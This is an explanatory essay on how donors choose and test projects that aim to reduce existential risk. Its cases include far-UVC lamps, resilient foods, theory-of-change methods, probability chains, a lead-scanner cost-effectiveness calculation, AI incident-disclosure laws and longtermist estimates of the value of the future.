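Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* describes a much narrower search. The team lists 150 to 400 ideas within a cause area. Two researchers independently spend two to twelve minutes rating each idea, and the team keeps about 50. For each of these, the team spends 40 minutes on the strength of the evidence, 15 minutes on the ways a charity might fail and 30 minutes on a cost-effectiveness estimate, then keeps about 15. Interviews with experts and work on the main uncertainties reduce these to around ten. The researchers then spend 700 to 900 hours on the finalists, which includes mapping the causal chain and judging the evidence for each link, and recommend two to four. An idea in global health policy has to look five times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes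 bed nets.

Charity Entrepreneurship's approach isn't purely intervention-first, because it still has to choose a cause area. According to its *How CE selects cause areas*, the organisation rotates between areas, partly because each has a limited supply of good ideas and founders. It gives more weight to empirical evidence and quick feedback than do most people in effective altruism (the movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good). It differs from Coefficient in what it does after choosing a cause. If no idea in the area matches the best ones in health and animal welfare, it recommends nothing there, however large the problem is.

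The order of the criteria would matter a lot for existential risk. Charity Entrepreneurship ranks beating the bar first, then evidence quality, having few ways to fail, variety, and finally the highest expected value. A researcher who followed that order for engineered pandemics would reject many projects for weak evidence before asking how much was at stake. The order is sensible for a new charity with two founders and little money, since they need to find out quickly if they are wasting their time.

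Even AIM loosens the method where evidence is limited. For its first animal-only round, which starts in February 2027, it is mostly recommending "frontier problems" instead of fully specified interventions. Its researchers are assessing over 100 problems, and founders will get three funded months to explore one and test theories of change before choosing a pilot. AIM is doing this because animal welfare has far fewer well-evidenced, ready-made interventions that others aren't already pursuing. The same is true of existential risk, probably to a greater degree.

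### Narrowing pandemics down to a lamp

Far-ultraviolet light is a good example of narrowing from a cause to an intervention. The cause is catastrophic pandemics. Airborne viruses are among the most worrying pathogens because they spread easily and are hard to stop. They spread much more readily indoors than outdoors, so the search narrows to the air in buildings, and then to far-ultraviolet lamps that kill germs in it. Each step makes the problem easier to work on but leaves something out, such as diseases that spread through food or insects.

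Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 254 nanometres, which can damage skin and eyes, so installers put them inside ducts or aim them above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps emit at around 222 nanometres, which is probably safe for people to sit under and can therefore disinfect the air between them. Engineers describe the effect in equivalent air changes per hour, the number of times clean air would have to replace the room's air each hour to remove live germs as fast as the lamps do. The US standard for hospitals is 8 to 12.

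Laboratory figures for far-UVC are far higher than that. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites work on airborne bacteria that found the equivalent of 35 to 184 air changes an hour. Estimates in the hundreds deserve some caution. One reader of a report on indoor air by 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, two organisations that study health policy and charitable priorities, objected that many such estimates come from computer models and from coronaviruses, which ultraviolet light kills unusually easily. The report's team agreed that the scepticism was warranted.

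Killing germs in a room is only useful if fewer people fall ill, and researchers can test that now. Care homes are a good place to test it because residents catch a lot of infections and spend most of their time indoors.

The best completed trial used conventional lamps. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, fitted lamps in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in alternating six-week periods, with matched zones as controls. They recorded 248 respiratory infections in the control periods and 227 with the lamps on. This reduction of about 9% could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase). A later analysis of the weekly trend found a statistically significant 12% reduction, but it deserves less weight because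 the team added it after the trial had run much longer than planned.

Kristensen and colleagues tested far-UVC in 12 Danish homes over one winter. Ten homes carried on as usual, one got lamps in its common rooms, and one got lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjusting for age, the rate of infections treated in hospital was 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, and 31% lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms. With one building in each lamp group and no randomisation, the trial can't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the homes. For example, the home with lamps only in common rooms cleaned those rooms every day, while the other lamp home did so weekly. One of the affiliations on the paper is the company that made the lamps. The team treats the results as preliminary, and the 88% figure is hard to take at face value because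 the home with more lamps had a smaller reduction.

Better trials are on the way. A French trial described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Hidden filters block the light in some of them, so nobody on site can tell which are working. The homes swap after one winter, and the second winter was due to end in April 2026. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, is also awarding roughly $1 million for research on far-UVC in realistic conditions, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). Philanthropists have a clear role in funding this research. Blueprint argues in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) that no company can afford the standard of evidence that cautious institutions want.

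If the lamps work, people benefit even if no catastrophe occurs. Shoubridge and colleagues calculate that a 9% reduction would mean 92 fewer respiratory infections a year for every 1,000 residents. A donor who thinks engineered pandemics are science fiction could still fund the lamps for that reason. The lamps also require less effort from people than masks do. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) describes this as a major attraction but warns that older hospitals may need costly custom installation. The lamps still depend on people leaving them on, and the Danish team found that someone had unplugged a few of theirs.

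The extrapolation starts with the jump from rooms to populations. 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities estimate that ideal use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light in every US public building would cut the overall spread of respiratory illness by 30% to 75%, with a median of 52.5%. The median is exactly the midpoint of the range, which gives an idea of how precise it is. Kraprayoon (2022), in *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, the first version of the report, had given 68% for a measles-like pathogen. After expert review, the revised version put more emphasis on the fact that no existing model connects what happens in a room to what happens in a population. (It suggests that $25,000 would pay for one, which sounds like a bargain.)

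If each infected person passes a virus to two others, a 52.5% cut in transmission lowers that number to 0.95 and the outbreak slowly dies out. A 30% cut lowers it only to 1.4, so the virus keeps spreading. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so even a 75% cut leaves almost four. 80,000 Hours worries about an attack with several engineered diseases that are as infectious as measles and incubate for three months. Lamps alone would slow such an attack but not stop it, and a capable attacker might choose a pathogen that resists ultraviolet light or spreads by another route.

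The same report estimates that upgrading all US public buildings would cost $120 billion to $420 billion, and it values a 1% reduction in the risk of another COVID-scale pandemic at $100 billion. On those figures, the upgrade pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 1.2% to 4.2%, even without counting any reduction in colds and flu. That is a reasonable argument for governments, but it concerns a repeat of COVID, and a donor can't use it to work out how much the lamps reduce the chance of extinction.

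### Food without sunlight

The second case starts from nuclear war, along with giant volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Any of these could fill the upper atmosphere with enough soot, dust or sulphur to ruin harvests for years. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. Most work on nuclear risk tries to prevent the war. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small organisation, instead studies what survivors could eat, which narrows a political problem to a set of engineering ones.

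Its candidates, known as resilient foods, include seaweed, hardy crops moved to warmer places, sugar made from wood fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. People can test much of this in peacetime. Seaweed farming is already a large industry, and companies already sell bacterial protein as animal feed. Engineers could convert part of one paper mill and time the work. Nutritionists could check how much of each food people can safely eat. Florian Jehn and colleagues estimated in 2024 that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months of starting to expand, but seaweed could replace only about 15% of what people eat now because it contains so much iodine.

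Without a catastrophe, these foods bring less benefit than lamps do. Most of them are more expensive than normal crops, so few people want to buy them today. The better argument for them is that they could also help in smaller shocks, which are much more likely. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 caused crop failures in Europe and North America the following summer, and parts of a plan for feeding people after a nuclear war would be useful in a year like that.

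Nobody can test the expansion itself. One pilot in a paper mill, with specialists and electricity available, is weak evidence about converting hundreds of mills while governments ban food exports and fuel runs short. A failed pilot would still be more informative than a successful one. If a conversion takes three years in peacetime, the plan won't work, because people would starve well before that. A three-month conversion would mean the plan has passed an easy version of the test. Likewise, failure in care homes would count heavily against the lamps, but success there would leave most questions about the extreme case unanswered.

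Pilots such as seaweed farm trials also can't show whether resilient foods reduce *existential* risk. A famine that killed five billion people would leave about three billion alive, so the answer depends on how likely such a famine is to lead to extinction or a permanent collapse.

### Weighing the three orders

The main argument for starting from the cause is that causes differ more in impact than projects within a cause do. An outstanding project in a crowded field can still beat a typical one in a neglected field, so the argument depends on the size of each difference. In 80,000 Hours' own figures for global health, switching cause makes a 20-fold difference and choosing the intervention a 5-fold one, which supports starting from the cause, though not overwhelmingly.

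For existential risk, nobody knows how the differences in effectiveness between causes compare with the differences within them. Researchers could measure how much health treatments vary because they could count the years of healthy life each treatment adds. No one has ranked pandemic or AI safety projects by results in a similar way, so projects within each of those causes might vary by a factor of three or a thousand.

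A search that begins with evidence favours whatever is easy to measure, as Charity Entrepreneurship's order of criteria shows. Searching by cause is also biased. Berger compares a funder's chosen programmes to the streetlight "under which you look for the keys of your impact", because they determine whom it hires and which organisations it meets. For example, a foundation with six AI specialists will find AI projects.

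The best thing about starting small is that funders learn quickly. The Australian and Danish trials had disappointing or confusing results, but they took only a few winters, and the French team has a much better design. Berger used to think that the best grants were either heavily studied or long shots with enormous payoffs, and that funders should avoid anything in between. He now thinks that middle-risk work such as policy advocacy and scientific research can compete. Research on far-UVC is a fair example of such work. But fast learning is only valuable if the lessons apply to existential risks, and a funder could spend ten years getting better at preventing colds without learning how to reduce those risks.

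Interventions also tend to become less cost-effective as they scale up. Charity Entrepreneurship has noted evidence of this among charities, especially in global health. A catastrophe adds to the problem because it changes the conditions an intervention works in as well as its scale.

For existential risk, narrowing seems the best default of the three. Proven interventions are too scarce to start from, and people can't act on a cause that has no project attached. A funder who takes this route should write down beforehand which result would make them drop the project, and which part of the extreme case the test leaves out. Some important work, such as an international treaty, will fail that standard because it can't be tried on a small scale, so the case for it has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

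### Suspicious convergence

Projects with everyday benefits make it easy to commit a mistake that Gregory Lewis, a doctor writing about effective altruism, called suspicious convergence. Lewis imagines an opera lover named Oliver who has concluded that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is the best way to promote that too.

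Oliver could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence. If 100 projects have unrelated scores on two goals, the chance that the same one comes top on both is 1 in 100. Goals such as reducing poverty and improving the far future probably do go together to some extent, which raises the odds. But the odds usually stay low, just as the fastest sprinter is very unlikely to hold the discus record even though good runners tend to be good throwers. Making a project the best for one goal often means sacrificing something the other goal needs. And one of the many projects that are merely good for the first goal will probably happen to be excellent for the second.

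Lewis was really criticising people who supported global poverty or animal charities, came to accept that the far future matters enormously, and then decided that their old charity was the best way to help it. They tended to call direct work on the future speculative without checking whether their own charity's long-run effects were any less speculative. A more careful defence of near-term work starts from cluelessness about long-run effects and needs separate discussion. Lewis admits making a similar argument for global poverty work, and stresses that a biased person may still be correct. Oliver's love of opera doesn't refute his argument, but it does give Eleanor a reason to run her own search.

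People who work on existential risk can make the mistake too. 80,000 Hours claims that problems affecting the future are potentially the largest in scale "nearly no matter what you value", and such broad agreement across different values is suspicious. Its more modest claim, that some work helps both present and future people, is not suspicious, because a project can easily be *good* for several goals and the warning applies only to claims that it is *best* for all of them.

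Lewis also suggests checking whether a new goal changes the details of a proposal, as it should if the goal is really driving the decision. Someone installing far-UVC to prevent winter infections would begin with care homes, where residents are frail and the trials are taking place. Someone preparing for the worst pandemic might begin with power stations, water plants and factories that make medical supplies, and would care a great deal about how quickly manufacturers could produce another million lamps. If a proposal claims to be the best option for both purposes but lists the same buildings for each, probably only one of the searches has been done.

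## How is a theory of change built and tested?

A donor who starts with catastrophic pandemics and settles on funding lamps in power stations still has to explain how the lamps would make extinction less likely. A theory of change sets out that explanation step by step, so that critics can identify the step they doubt. The method comes from the evaluation of American anti-poverty programmes, where researchers could often show that a programme had achieved little but couldn't explain why.

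### Origins in programme evaluation

Nobody seems to know who first used the phrase "theory of change". The Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* traces the idea through several decades of work by evaluators. Evaluators had long used diagrams called logical frameworks, which connect a programme's inputs (such as money and staff) to its activities, its outputs (what the activities directly produce, such as trained students) and its outcomes (what changes as a result). The diagrams were less help with large community programmes, whose organisers often hadn't made clear what they were trying to do or how. In the 1990s the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, ran a roundtable on the problem. Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a chapter in the roundtable's 1995 book, popularised the term and showed how much a simple plan can leave unstated.

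One of Weiss's examples is a scheme that teaches disadvantaged young people job skills and good work habits. She breaks it into fifteen steps. Young people have to hear about the training, sign up and keep attending. Trainers have to teach well, and the trainees have to learn. Decent jobs must be available nearby, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay. If each step works for 90% of the people who reach it, only about 21% complete all fifteen (0.9 to the power of 15), and some of those would have found work anyway. Weiss reports that even the best schemes raised employment by perhaps 5% to 10%.

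The scheme's organisers also assume that young people are out of work because they lack skills and habits. If the real cause is a shortage of jobs, excellent teaching won't help much.

Weiss wanted evaluators to follow each step and find out which one failed. A job-training scheme that recruits nobody and one whose graduates nobody hires have the same effect on unemployment but need different fixes. Checking each step matters even more for existential risk, because funders can rarely observe success and can check only the earlier steps.

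### Working backward

*An Introduction to Theory of Change* gives a five-step procedure, partly adapted from a 2005 Aspen guide. Planners identify a long-term goal, work backward to its preconditions, choose activities that would create those preconditions, attach an indicator to each one, and write a narrative that connects these parts.

In the example of the respirator stockpile for power and water crews, the goal has to be what the donor cares about, which is preventing a terrible pandemic from leading to permanent collapse. "Crews have masks" is much too early a step to be the goal. The planner works backward from the goal to power and water staying on, then to crews coming to work, and finally to masks stored near the plants.

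The Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003) tell planners to ask at each step what has to be in place for the outcome to happen, and whether those preconditions are sufficient. The second question is easier to forget. A water plant needs chlorine as well as masked crews, so a plan to keep it running needs a second branch for the people who make and deliver chlorine. A planner who started with a warehouse of masks instead of the outcome might have missed this.

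Each step should also name who acts. "Masks reach the crews" doesn't specify who hands them out, while "the plant manager hands out masks from a store on site" makes it clear that the plan needs the manager's agreement and some practice. Actions that could fail separately, such as passing a regulation and enforcing it, should be separate steps.

Then the planner writes down the assumption behind each link and an indicator that would test it. Nobody can fully test in peacetime whether crews trust their masks enough to come to work, but a drill can test an easier version. A good indicator specifies who should change, in what way, by how much and by when. For example, by the end of 2028, 90% of shift workers at 50 plants should be wearing a properly fitted mask within three days of an unannounced alert.

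Finally, the donor should decide in advance what result would show that the link has broken. For example, the donor might stop buying masks if fewer than half of the workers manage it in two drills. Without a rule, someone could blame a 40% result on bad weather. Weiss similarly warned that planners can word a theory so loosely that any data will fit it, unless they also state what they are *not* assuming.

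The usual alternative is to plan forward from the skills available. Researchers write papers and lawyers bring lawsuits, and each group then looks for a story that connects its work to a safer world. They nearly always find one, because almost any competent activity *could* help. If they work backward, they have to ask which activity is most likely to bring about the precondition, and the answer may be something they don't know how to do. Skills still matter, since a plan that nobody can carry out is useless, but it makes sense to consider them last, when choosing between activities that would all serve the goal.

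Weiss expected many practitioners to dislike analysing their intuitions, and colleagues to discover that they had been working from conflicting theories. In her example, a preschool teacher gives children unconditional affection while the supervisor wants them to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours. Publishing the assumptions also gives opponents something to attack. Weiss thought the arguments were worth having because people with conflicting theories may be cancelling out each other's work.

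### How a group of lawyers planned

Lawyers have an obvious skill to plan forward from, but some of them try to avoid planning that way. *Existential Advocacy*, John Bliss's 2024 article in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, studies lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk. Bliss spent five months in 2021 and 2022 observing 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project, a non-profit that students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020. He also interviewed 53 people there and at other organisations.

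Bliss came to take part in the group's strategy discussions, broadly agrees with its aims, and accepts that his good relations with its members probably colour some of his interpretations. His study is still good evidence of how the group made decisions, though a hostile observer might have described the same meetings less warmly. It wasn't designed to test whether those decisions reduced any risk.

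The group began without a fixed cause and compared problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. It first focused on engineered pandemics, partly because lawsuits looked like a useful way to deal with unsafe laboratories. It considered AI highly important and neglected but harder to influence. As legal and political openings appeared, it judged AI more tractable and switched to it. Members worked through such changes at retreats on the theory of change, including a three-day one that Bliss attended.

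The group's map started from a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". In its report, the group called this goal "far too vague to guide our decision-making", but kept it so that every later step would have something to connect to. One branch worked backward from policymakers knowing and valuing research on existential risk. To get there, the group would build relationships with policymakers and encourage its affiliates to take policy jobs, and before that it would form ties with organisations already doing advocacy. These steps are sensible and fairly easy to check. Most of the difficulty is in getting from policymakers who value the research to a safe future.

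The group acted on its analysis by hiring a litigation team that included a Dutch judge and a Costa Rican human rights lawyer. The team later moved towards advising on legislation. Before commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, members debated at length whether their comments would change anything and how else they could use the time. Such deliberation is unusual in the profession. Bliss cites a 2008 survey in which only 14% of public interest law organisations had extensive formal processes for making decisions.

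Bliss found several tensions. Lawyers normally answer to a client, but future generations can't give instructions. Some members thought that following the wishes of people alive today would be "almost irresponsible", because people tend to ignore unlikely disasters. Most also wanted to answer to the living, and some reminded themselves that $5,000 spent on an event could have saved a child's life. Answering to the living was harder because the wider movement was disproportionately white, male and from rich countries, and some diplomats from poorer countries saw existential risk as a distraction from their own people's problems.

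Constant doubt also both helped and hindered the group. It let members change course when the evidence changed, but one participant complained that an organisation can't alter its trajectory every few weeks. Members sounded more certain when they spoke to policymakers than they did among themselves. The habits that helped them plan, such as welcoming dissent and distrusting strong emotion, are close to the opposite of what researchers think builds a mass movement. Bliss leaves open how far the group should try to become a mass movement. But if its theory of change needs broad public support, the culture that produced it may be badly suited to carrying it out.

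### The arithmetic of chains and routes

Once the links are on paper, a planner can give each one a probability. Suppose a donor funds work on a safety test for AI systems. The chance that researchers develop a test that works is 0.5. If they do, the chance that a regulator adopts it is 0.4. If the regulator adopts it, companies apply it properly with probability 0.3, and if they do that, it catches a dangerous system that they would otherwise have released with probability 0.2. The chance that everything works is:

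0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%

Doubling any of the four numbers would double the result, but some have more room to improve than others. Making the first link certain would only double the result, while making the last link certain would multiply it by five. Other things being equal, the weakest link is the best place to look for improvements.

People tend to overestimate the chance that a long chain will succeed. They judge the whole plan by how plausible a typical step sounds, and extra detail can make a story more convincing even though every added condition makes it less likely. Small overestimates also compound. If a planner sets each probability 20% too high, a four-link chain comes out about twice as likely as it should, and a ten-link chain about six times. Leaving out a link can be just as bad. If companies must also find the test affordable, and there is a 50% chance that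 they will, the estimate halves to 0.6%.

Listing only one route causes the opposite error. If the regulator refuses to adopt the test, an insurer might still demand it, or a company might use it voluntarily. When any of several independent routes would be enough, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of their chances of failure. With routes at 1.2%, 5% and 10%, that is:

1 − (0.988 × 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.155, or 15.5%

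A donor who looked only at the first route would underestimate the plan's chance of success by a factor of about 13. A sceptic can make almost any plan look hopeless by considering only one route, splitting it into ten steps and giving each a reasonable-sounding 50%, which leaves a chance of about 0.1%.

Lawsuits show how easy it is to miss a route. In the Legal Priorities Project's internal documents, Bliss found the argument that even a lost case can educate the public about a problem, attract funding or strengthen a negotiating position. Someone who counts only the chance that a judge orders a laboratory to stop will undervalue the case. (An advocate who wants to sue anyway will also find this argument convenient.)

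Both formulas can give the wrong answer because links and routes are rarely independent. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and each of four links has an 80% chance of holding in a friendly climate and a 20% chance in a hostile one. Each link then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, about 21%. The chain is more than three times as likely to work as the simple product implies because the links tend to hold or fail together.

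This kind of dependence makes backup routes less useful. Two independent routes with a 50% chance each would give a 75% chance that at least one works. If both depend on the same political climate, the figure falls to 66%, because in a hostile climate the backup will probably fail too. Dependence can also be negative, so that success at one link makes the next one harder. For example, a strict law may provoke companies to lobby harder against its enforcement.

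To avoid errors in a chain of probabilities, a planner can estimate the probability of each link assuming that all the earlier ones have held, as in the safety test example. It also helps to estimate the final result directly, from how often similar efforts have succeeded, before multiplying the links' probabilities. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, the planner has probably left out a link or another route to the result.

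### Coefficient Giving's lead scanner

Funders use back-of-the-envelope calculations on real grants. These are rough, explicit estimates of a project's effect per dollar, built from a few guessed inputs. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) includes one for a project, costing about $350,000, to test a handheld X-ray scanner that detects lead in paint. Researchers would measure 200 to 300 painted samples with both the scanner and laboratory equipment. If the results agreed well enough, the scanner could become an official reference method, regulators could use it to find illegal paint, and producers would have to remove the lead.

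| Input | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the scanner becomes a reference method | 50% | 40–75% |
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 5% | 5–20% |
| Share of the burden in countries that adopt the scanner | 20% | 10–40% |
| Cut in leaded paint from formal producers (60% of the market) | 20% | 10–30% |
| Cut in leaded paint from informal producers (40% of the market) | 50% | 25–90% |
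| Share of the credit due to developing the method | 10% | 5–20% |
| Years by which the grant speeds up development | 8 | none given |

Paint causes 5% of exposure and countries with 20% of the burden adopt the scanner, so the scanner can affect 1% of the total. In those countries it removes 20% of the formal market's 60% share and 50% of the informal market's 40% share, which comes to 12% + 20% = 32% of the problem. The expected reduction is therefore:

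50% × 1% × 32% = 0.16%

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, a shorter account of the same grant, describes this as 0.16% of the global lead burden, though the detailed calculation covers only low- and middle-income countries.

Coefficient then values the reduction in its own unit, the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. It values the harm that lead does to each year's 117 million newborns at about 2.3 trillion units, and 0.16% of that is about 3.6 billion. It multiplies this by 0.1, because developing the method deserves only part of the credit for what scanning achieves, by 8 for the years of speed-up, and by 0.8 for its own share of the credit for development. The result is about 2.3 billion units, or 23,000 years of healthy life. Dividing by the cost gives a return of roughly 6,500 to 1, well above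 Coefficient's minimum of about 2,000 to 1.

The 0.16% is the expected yearly effect of scanning, whoever pays for the rest of the work, not the effect of the $350,000 alone. After the three adjustments, Coefficient claims credit for about 0.1% of a single year's burden.

Coefficient found that the grant would still clear the bar if any one input fell to the pessimistic end of its range. But several estimates could be too optimistic at once, especially if the same hopeful person made them all. If every input with a range takes its pessimistic value, with the market shares unchanged, the return falls to about 650 to 1, far below the bar. If they all take their optimistic values, it rises to more than 250,000 to 1. A sceptic should first question the eight-year speed-up. Coefficient gives no range for it, despite calling it speculative, and the grant would miss the bar if the true figure were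 below about two and a half years.

These problems do not mean that the grant was a mistake. It cost little, the early links were easy to test, and the calculation shows an outsider exactly which steps to question. Calling the scanner "highly promising" without explanation would have hidden all of these problems.

### Laws that make AI developers disclose

Laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents are a harder case. A safety framework states which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In November 2026, The Paypers reported that California's law, SB 53, had been in force since January and required published frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them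 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day, and the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that it will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

Working backward from a lower chance of catastrophe gives a chain like this:

| Link | Who has to act | Position in December 2026 | A sign that it has failed |
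|---|---|---|---|
| States pass the laws | Legislators and governors | Achieved in three states | Already settled |
| The laws take effect | State officials | Achieved in California; weeks away in New York and Illinois | A court or Congress blocks them |
| Developers publish honest frameworks and report incidents fully | Companies | Legally required in California; full honesty is assumed | A leak reveals a serious incident that nobody reported |
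| The disclosures reveal a dangerous problem in time | Company staff, auditors and officials | Assumed | The frameworks are too vague for anyone to tell if a company has broken them |
| Someone with power acts on it | Regulators, legislators and company boards | Assumed | After three years of reports, nobody can name a decision that changed |
| The action prevents the catastrophe | Developers, including those outside these states | Assumed | Another developer releases an equally dangerous system anyway |

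Campaigners have already won the most visible part, which is an achievement, but all of the reduction in risk depends on the rows in the lower half of the table.

Even the middle of the chain requires care in judging counterfactual impact. Several leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it, so the laws have changed less for them than for companies that would have published nothing. The laws also make it harder for a company to stop publishing when competition increases. But the companies write the frameworks themselves and can choose cautious wording. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the New York law covers, so embarrassment will probably do more than the fine to keep them honest.

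The reporting deadlines suggest that the laws would help most with a catastrophe that follows smaller incidents officials can learn from. A report that arrives after 15 days, or even 72 hours, is little use if the disaster is already under way, so incident reporting contributes almost nothing if the first dangerous failure is itself the catastrophe.

To see how the numbers work, imagine an AI system that will cause an existential catastrophe unless something changes. Suppose the chance that developers comply properly is 0.9, the chance that their disclosures reveal the danger in time is 0.3, the chance that someone powerful acts is 0.3, and the chance that the action works is 0.2. Multiplying these gives about 1.6%. If the laws had still been bills with a 40% chance of passing, the figure would have been 0.65%. (These numbers are invented, and reasonable people could easily disagree about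 the last three by a factor of ten in total.)

Passing the laws more than doubled the chance that the chain works, but another dollar spent persuading California to pass SB 53 would now achieve nothing. The next dollar should go toward strengthening the remaining weak links. It might pay for technical experts who can read the incident reports, outside researchers who compare frameworks with what companies do, or help for whistleblowers. A campaign for the same law in a fourth state would mostly duplicate what the existing laws do, unless it reached new developers or added stronger requirements, as Illinois did with audits.

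The laws could also work by other routes. Incident reports might give legislators the evidence to pass something stricter, and a court might use a company's published framework to judge whether it had been negligent. The laws could also do harm, because officials might feel reassured by the documents and drop plans for stronger rules. The formula for combining routes doesn't account for harm, so a planner has to estimate it separately and subtract it.

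Some of these links can be checked within a year or two, and others only in an emergency. The chain also has to be complete before dangerous systems arrive, so an audit requirement that starts in 2028 is worth less to someone who expects those systems in 2027.

### Testing a published theory

Most theories of change in this field are about people. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which paid early-career researchers to work on existential-risk projects for eight weeks in summer 2023, published an unusually detailed one. ERA recruits promising people, improves their skills, introduces them to experts and lets them test whether research suits them. It expects that more of them will then take up careers in the field and do better work, which will reduce existential risk. ERA listed its assumptions, gave its confidence in most of them, and described how the programme might fail. This detail makes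 its theory a good example to check for three common faults.

The first fault is stopping at outputs. ERA names lower existential risk as its final aim, and it looks beyond the eight weeks to fellows' later careers. But the detailed part of its theory ends with more and better researchers. It doesn't say which research would lower the risk, who would have to read it, or what they would do differently. ERA also put what counts as "better" research outside the scope of its account. This is understandable for a small training programme, since fellows choose their own projects. Still, a donor comparing the fellowship with respirators needs those missing steps, because research can't prevent a pandemic unless someone acts on it.

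Leaping between steps is harder to spot, because each step may have some evidence attached to it. ERA had high confidence that networking leads to collaboration. Part of its support was a survey in which earlier fellows rated networking as the most valuable part of the programme. People can enjoy meeting each other and never work together, so the survey supports a different claim. (ERA also cited academic studies, which are more to the point.)

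The link to careers has a similar gap. From personal contacts and what it called "rough googling", ERA estimated that about 80% of former fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk and about 60% were doing research directly. These figures are encouraging, but applicants to such a fellowship are already keen. If 50% would have gone into research anyway, the programme added one researcher for every ten fellows, and if 60% would have, it added none. ERA had more than 600 applicants in its latest round, so it could track what the ones it nearly accepted go on to do. That comparison would be imperfect, since ERA presumably picked the stronger candidates, but far better than none. To its credit, ERA gave its lowest confidence rating to the assumption that fellows would stay in the field.

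ERA prepared to revise its theory of change by planning to collect more data on its alumni, asking readers to criticise the theory and publishing a list of open questions. However, it didn't publish a result that would make it change course. For instance, it said that satisfaction scores below "our set standard" would count as a failure, but didn't give the standard. Coefficient's estimate for a tuberculosis drug trial is an example of an actual revision. More than a year after making the grant, staff cut the estimated chance of success from 40% to 30%, raised the expected speed-up from one year to three, and assumed that widespread use would take 18 years instead of 8. Some of these changes raised the estimated return and others lowered it, but overall it went up.

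ERA also noticed a deeper problem with its own theory. The fellowship can count as a success whether a fellow stays in existential-risk research, and so becomes a researcher, or leaves for other valuable work after discovering that research didn't suit them. ERA asked whether it could reliably tell success from "simply rationalising all positive outcomes". It can, if it writes down before the results come in how many fellows it expects to stay, how many it thinks would have stayed without the programme, and how small the difference would have to be for it to spend the money on something else.

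## How much is a small reduction in existential risk worth?

A donor might conclude from a chain of probabilities that a $10 million project lowers the chance of human extinction this century by one in a million. To compare the project with bed nets, the donor also needs to know how much would be lost if humanity died out. If the donor counts only the eight billion or so people alive today, the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If the donor also counts everyone who might live in the future, the expected number could be in the billions. The gap between those answers depends partly on ethics and partly on the factual question of how dangerous later centuries will be.

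### The argument from the size of the future

Bostrom's argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) rests on the ethical assumptions that lives are usually good, that two such lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it happens and whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject the last part. They think it is good to help people who exist or will exist anyway, but see no loss if a happy person is never born, so they would not accept most of the argument.

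The next premise is that the future could contain a huge number of lives. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. If a billion people live on it at a time and each lives for a hundred years, there are 10¹⁶ lives to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives. Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them raises the number of possible lives to at least 10⁵².

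In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the expected number of future lives, so the largest scenarios dominate. If humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and never leaves Earth, they estimate 10¹⁴ future lives. If it fills the Milky Way, the figure is 10³⁶, and even a 1-in-10,000 chance of that adds 10³² to the expected number. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as cautious, but they also use 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculation about space.

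They then have to show that anyone can affect the far future at all, since the predictable effects of most actions fade quickly. They answer that extinction is a "persistent state", because once humanity is gone it will almost certainly stay gone. They also expect humanity to last for a very long time if it survives the coming century, so anything that shifts the odds between extinction and survival still matters in a million years.

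The remaining premise is that people can reduce existential risk at a reasonable price. The table gives Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of how many lives spending $100 would save on average.

| Use of the $100 | With 10²⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
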